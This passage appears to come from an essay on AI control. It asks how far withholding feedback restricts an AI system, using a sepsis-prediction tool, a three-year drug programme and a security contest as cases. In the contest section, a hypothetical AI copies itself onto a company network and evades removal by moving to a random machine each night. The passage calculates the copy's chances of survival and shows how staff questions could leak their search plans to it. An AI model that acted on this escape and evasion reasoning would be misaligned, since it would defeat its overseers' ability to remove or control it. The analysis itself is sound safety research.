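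Withholding feedback barely restricts the system here, and it would restrict a more capable system even less. However, this judgment assumes that the setting is as well understood as it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they have recognised sepsis. The test records included these prescriptions, but a hospital that needed an early warning wouldn't have made them yet. Repeating the same tests would have produced the same misleading score.

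### A long project in a changing setting

A three-year programme to develop a drug is much harder to plan without feedback. Suppose the system has twenty candidate drugs, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being safe and effective. The system will not learn the results of any trial, and it must decide now which drug the factory will make.

No plan is certain to work, because the odds already account for everything the system could work out from known chemistry. It can't give patients all twenty drugs at once, since they may interact badly. Without feedback, its best plan has a one in ten chance of success. If it could see the trial results, it would succeed whenever at least one of the twenty drugs worked, which is 88 per cent of the time.

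The plan would also go out of date. If there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a supplier closes, a regulator changes the rules or something else disrupts it, the plan has a 16 per cent chance of lasting three years without disruption.

But the people who run the trials can observe the results even if the system can't, so the system could tell them to test the drugs in a certain order and make the first one that works. The programme would then find a working drug 88 per cent of the time, although the system never saw a result. Suppliers and regulators are harder to plan for, because they can cause problems the system didn't foresee. The staff would then have to use their own judgement or ask the system for a new plan, and asking would give it feedback.

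The restriction is therefore severe if nobody can adjust the plan, and much milder if only the system lacks feedback. Better simulations could weaken the restriction further. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, note that clinical trials take years and ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer. But feedback alone doesn't make a system good at open-ended projects. When Kapoor and colleagues tested leading agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

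### A contest with people who respond

In the last case, an AI system has put a copy of itself on a company's network, and the security staff want to remove it. The staff can inspect one of the network's twenty machines each day, and the copy can move each night. The copy gets no information about what the staff are doing.

As in matching pennies, the copy's best strategy is to pick at random, in this case a new random machine each night. The staff then have a one in twenty chance of finding it each day, whatever they do. The copy has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100. A copy that could see which machine was next would never be caught this way.

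The staff can also change the conditions the system operates under, for example by switching off all twenty machines at once or installing software that inspects every machine each hour. A system without feedback has to foresee such responses, and the Chinese chess experiments suggest that this is hard. The models predicted their opponent's next move only about half the time, even though they could see the board and the rules were fixed.

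Rivals may have AI systems of their own. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that running a company successfully means having an edge over others trying to do the same, and asks how an AI system could have one if everybody can use a copy. A system without feedback would be at a disadvantage against an equally capable rival that received it. Cotra answers that people without AI advice might no longer be able to compete at all, so a system without feedback could still beat much less capable opponents.

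Withholding feedback is a strong restriction in a long contest, where each response gives the other side another chance to win. It restricts a system much less when the first move ends the contest. Someone who has the password to a bank account can empty the account before the owner can react. The restriction also fails if the people on the other side talk to the system. For example, if security staff asked the system whether it had a copy on machine 12, they would be telling it where they planned to look.
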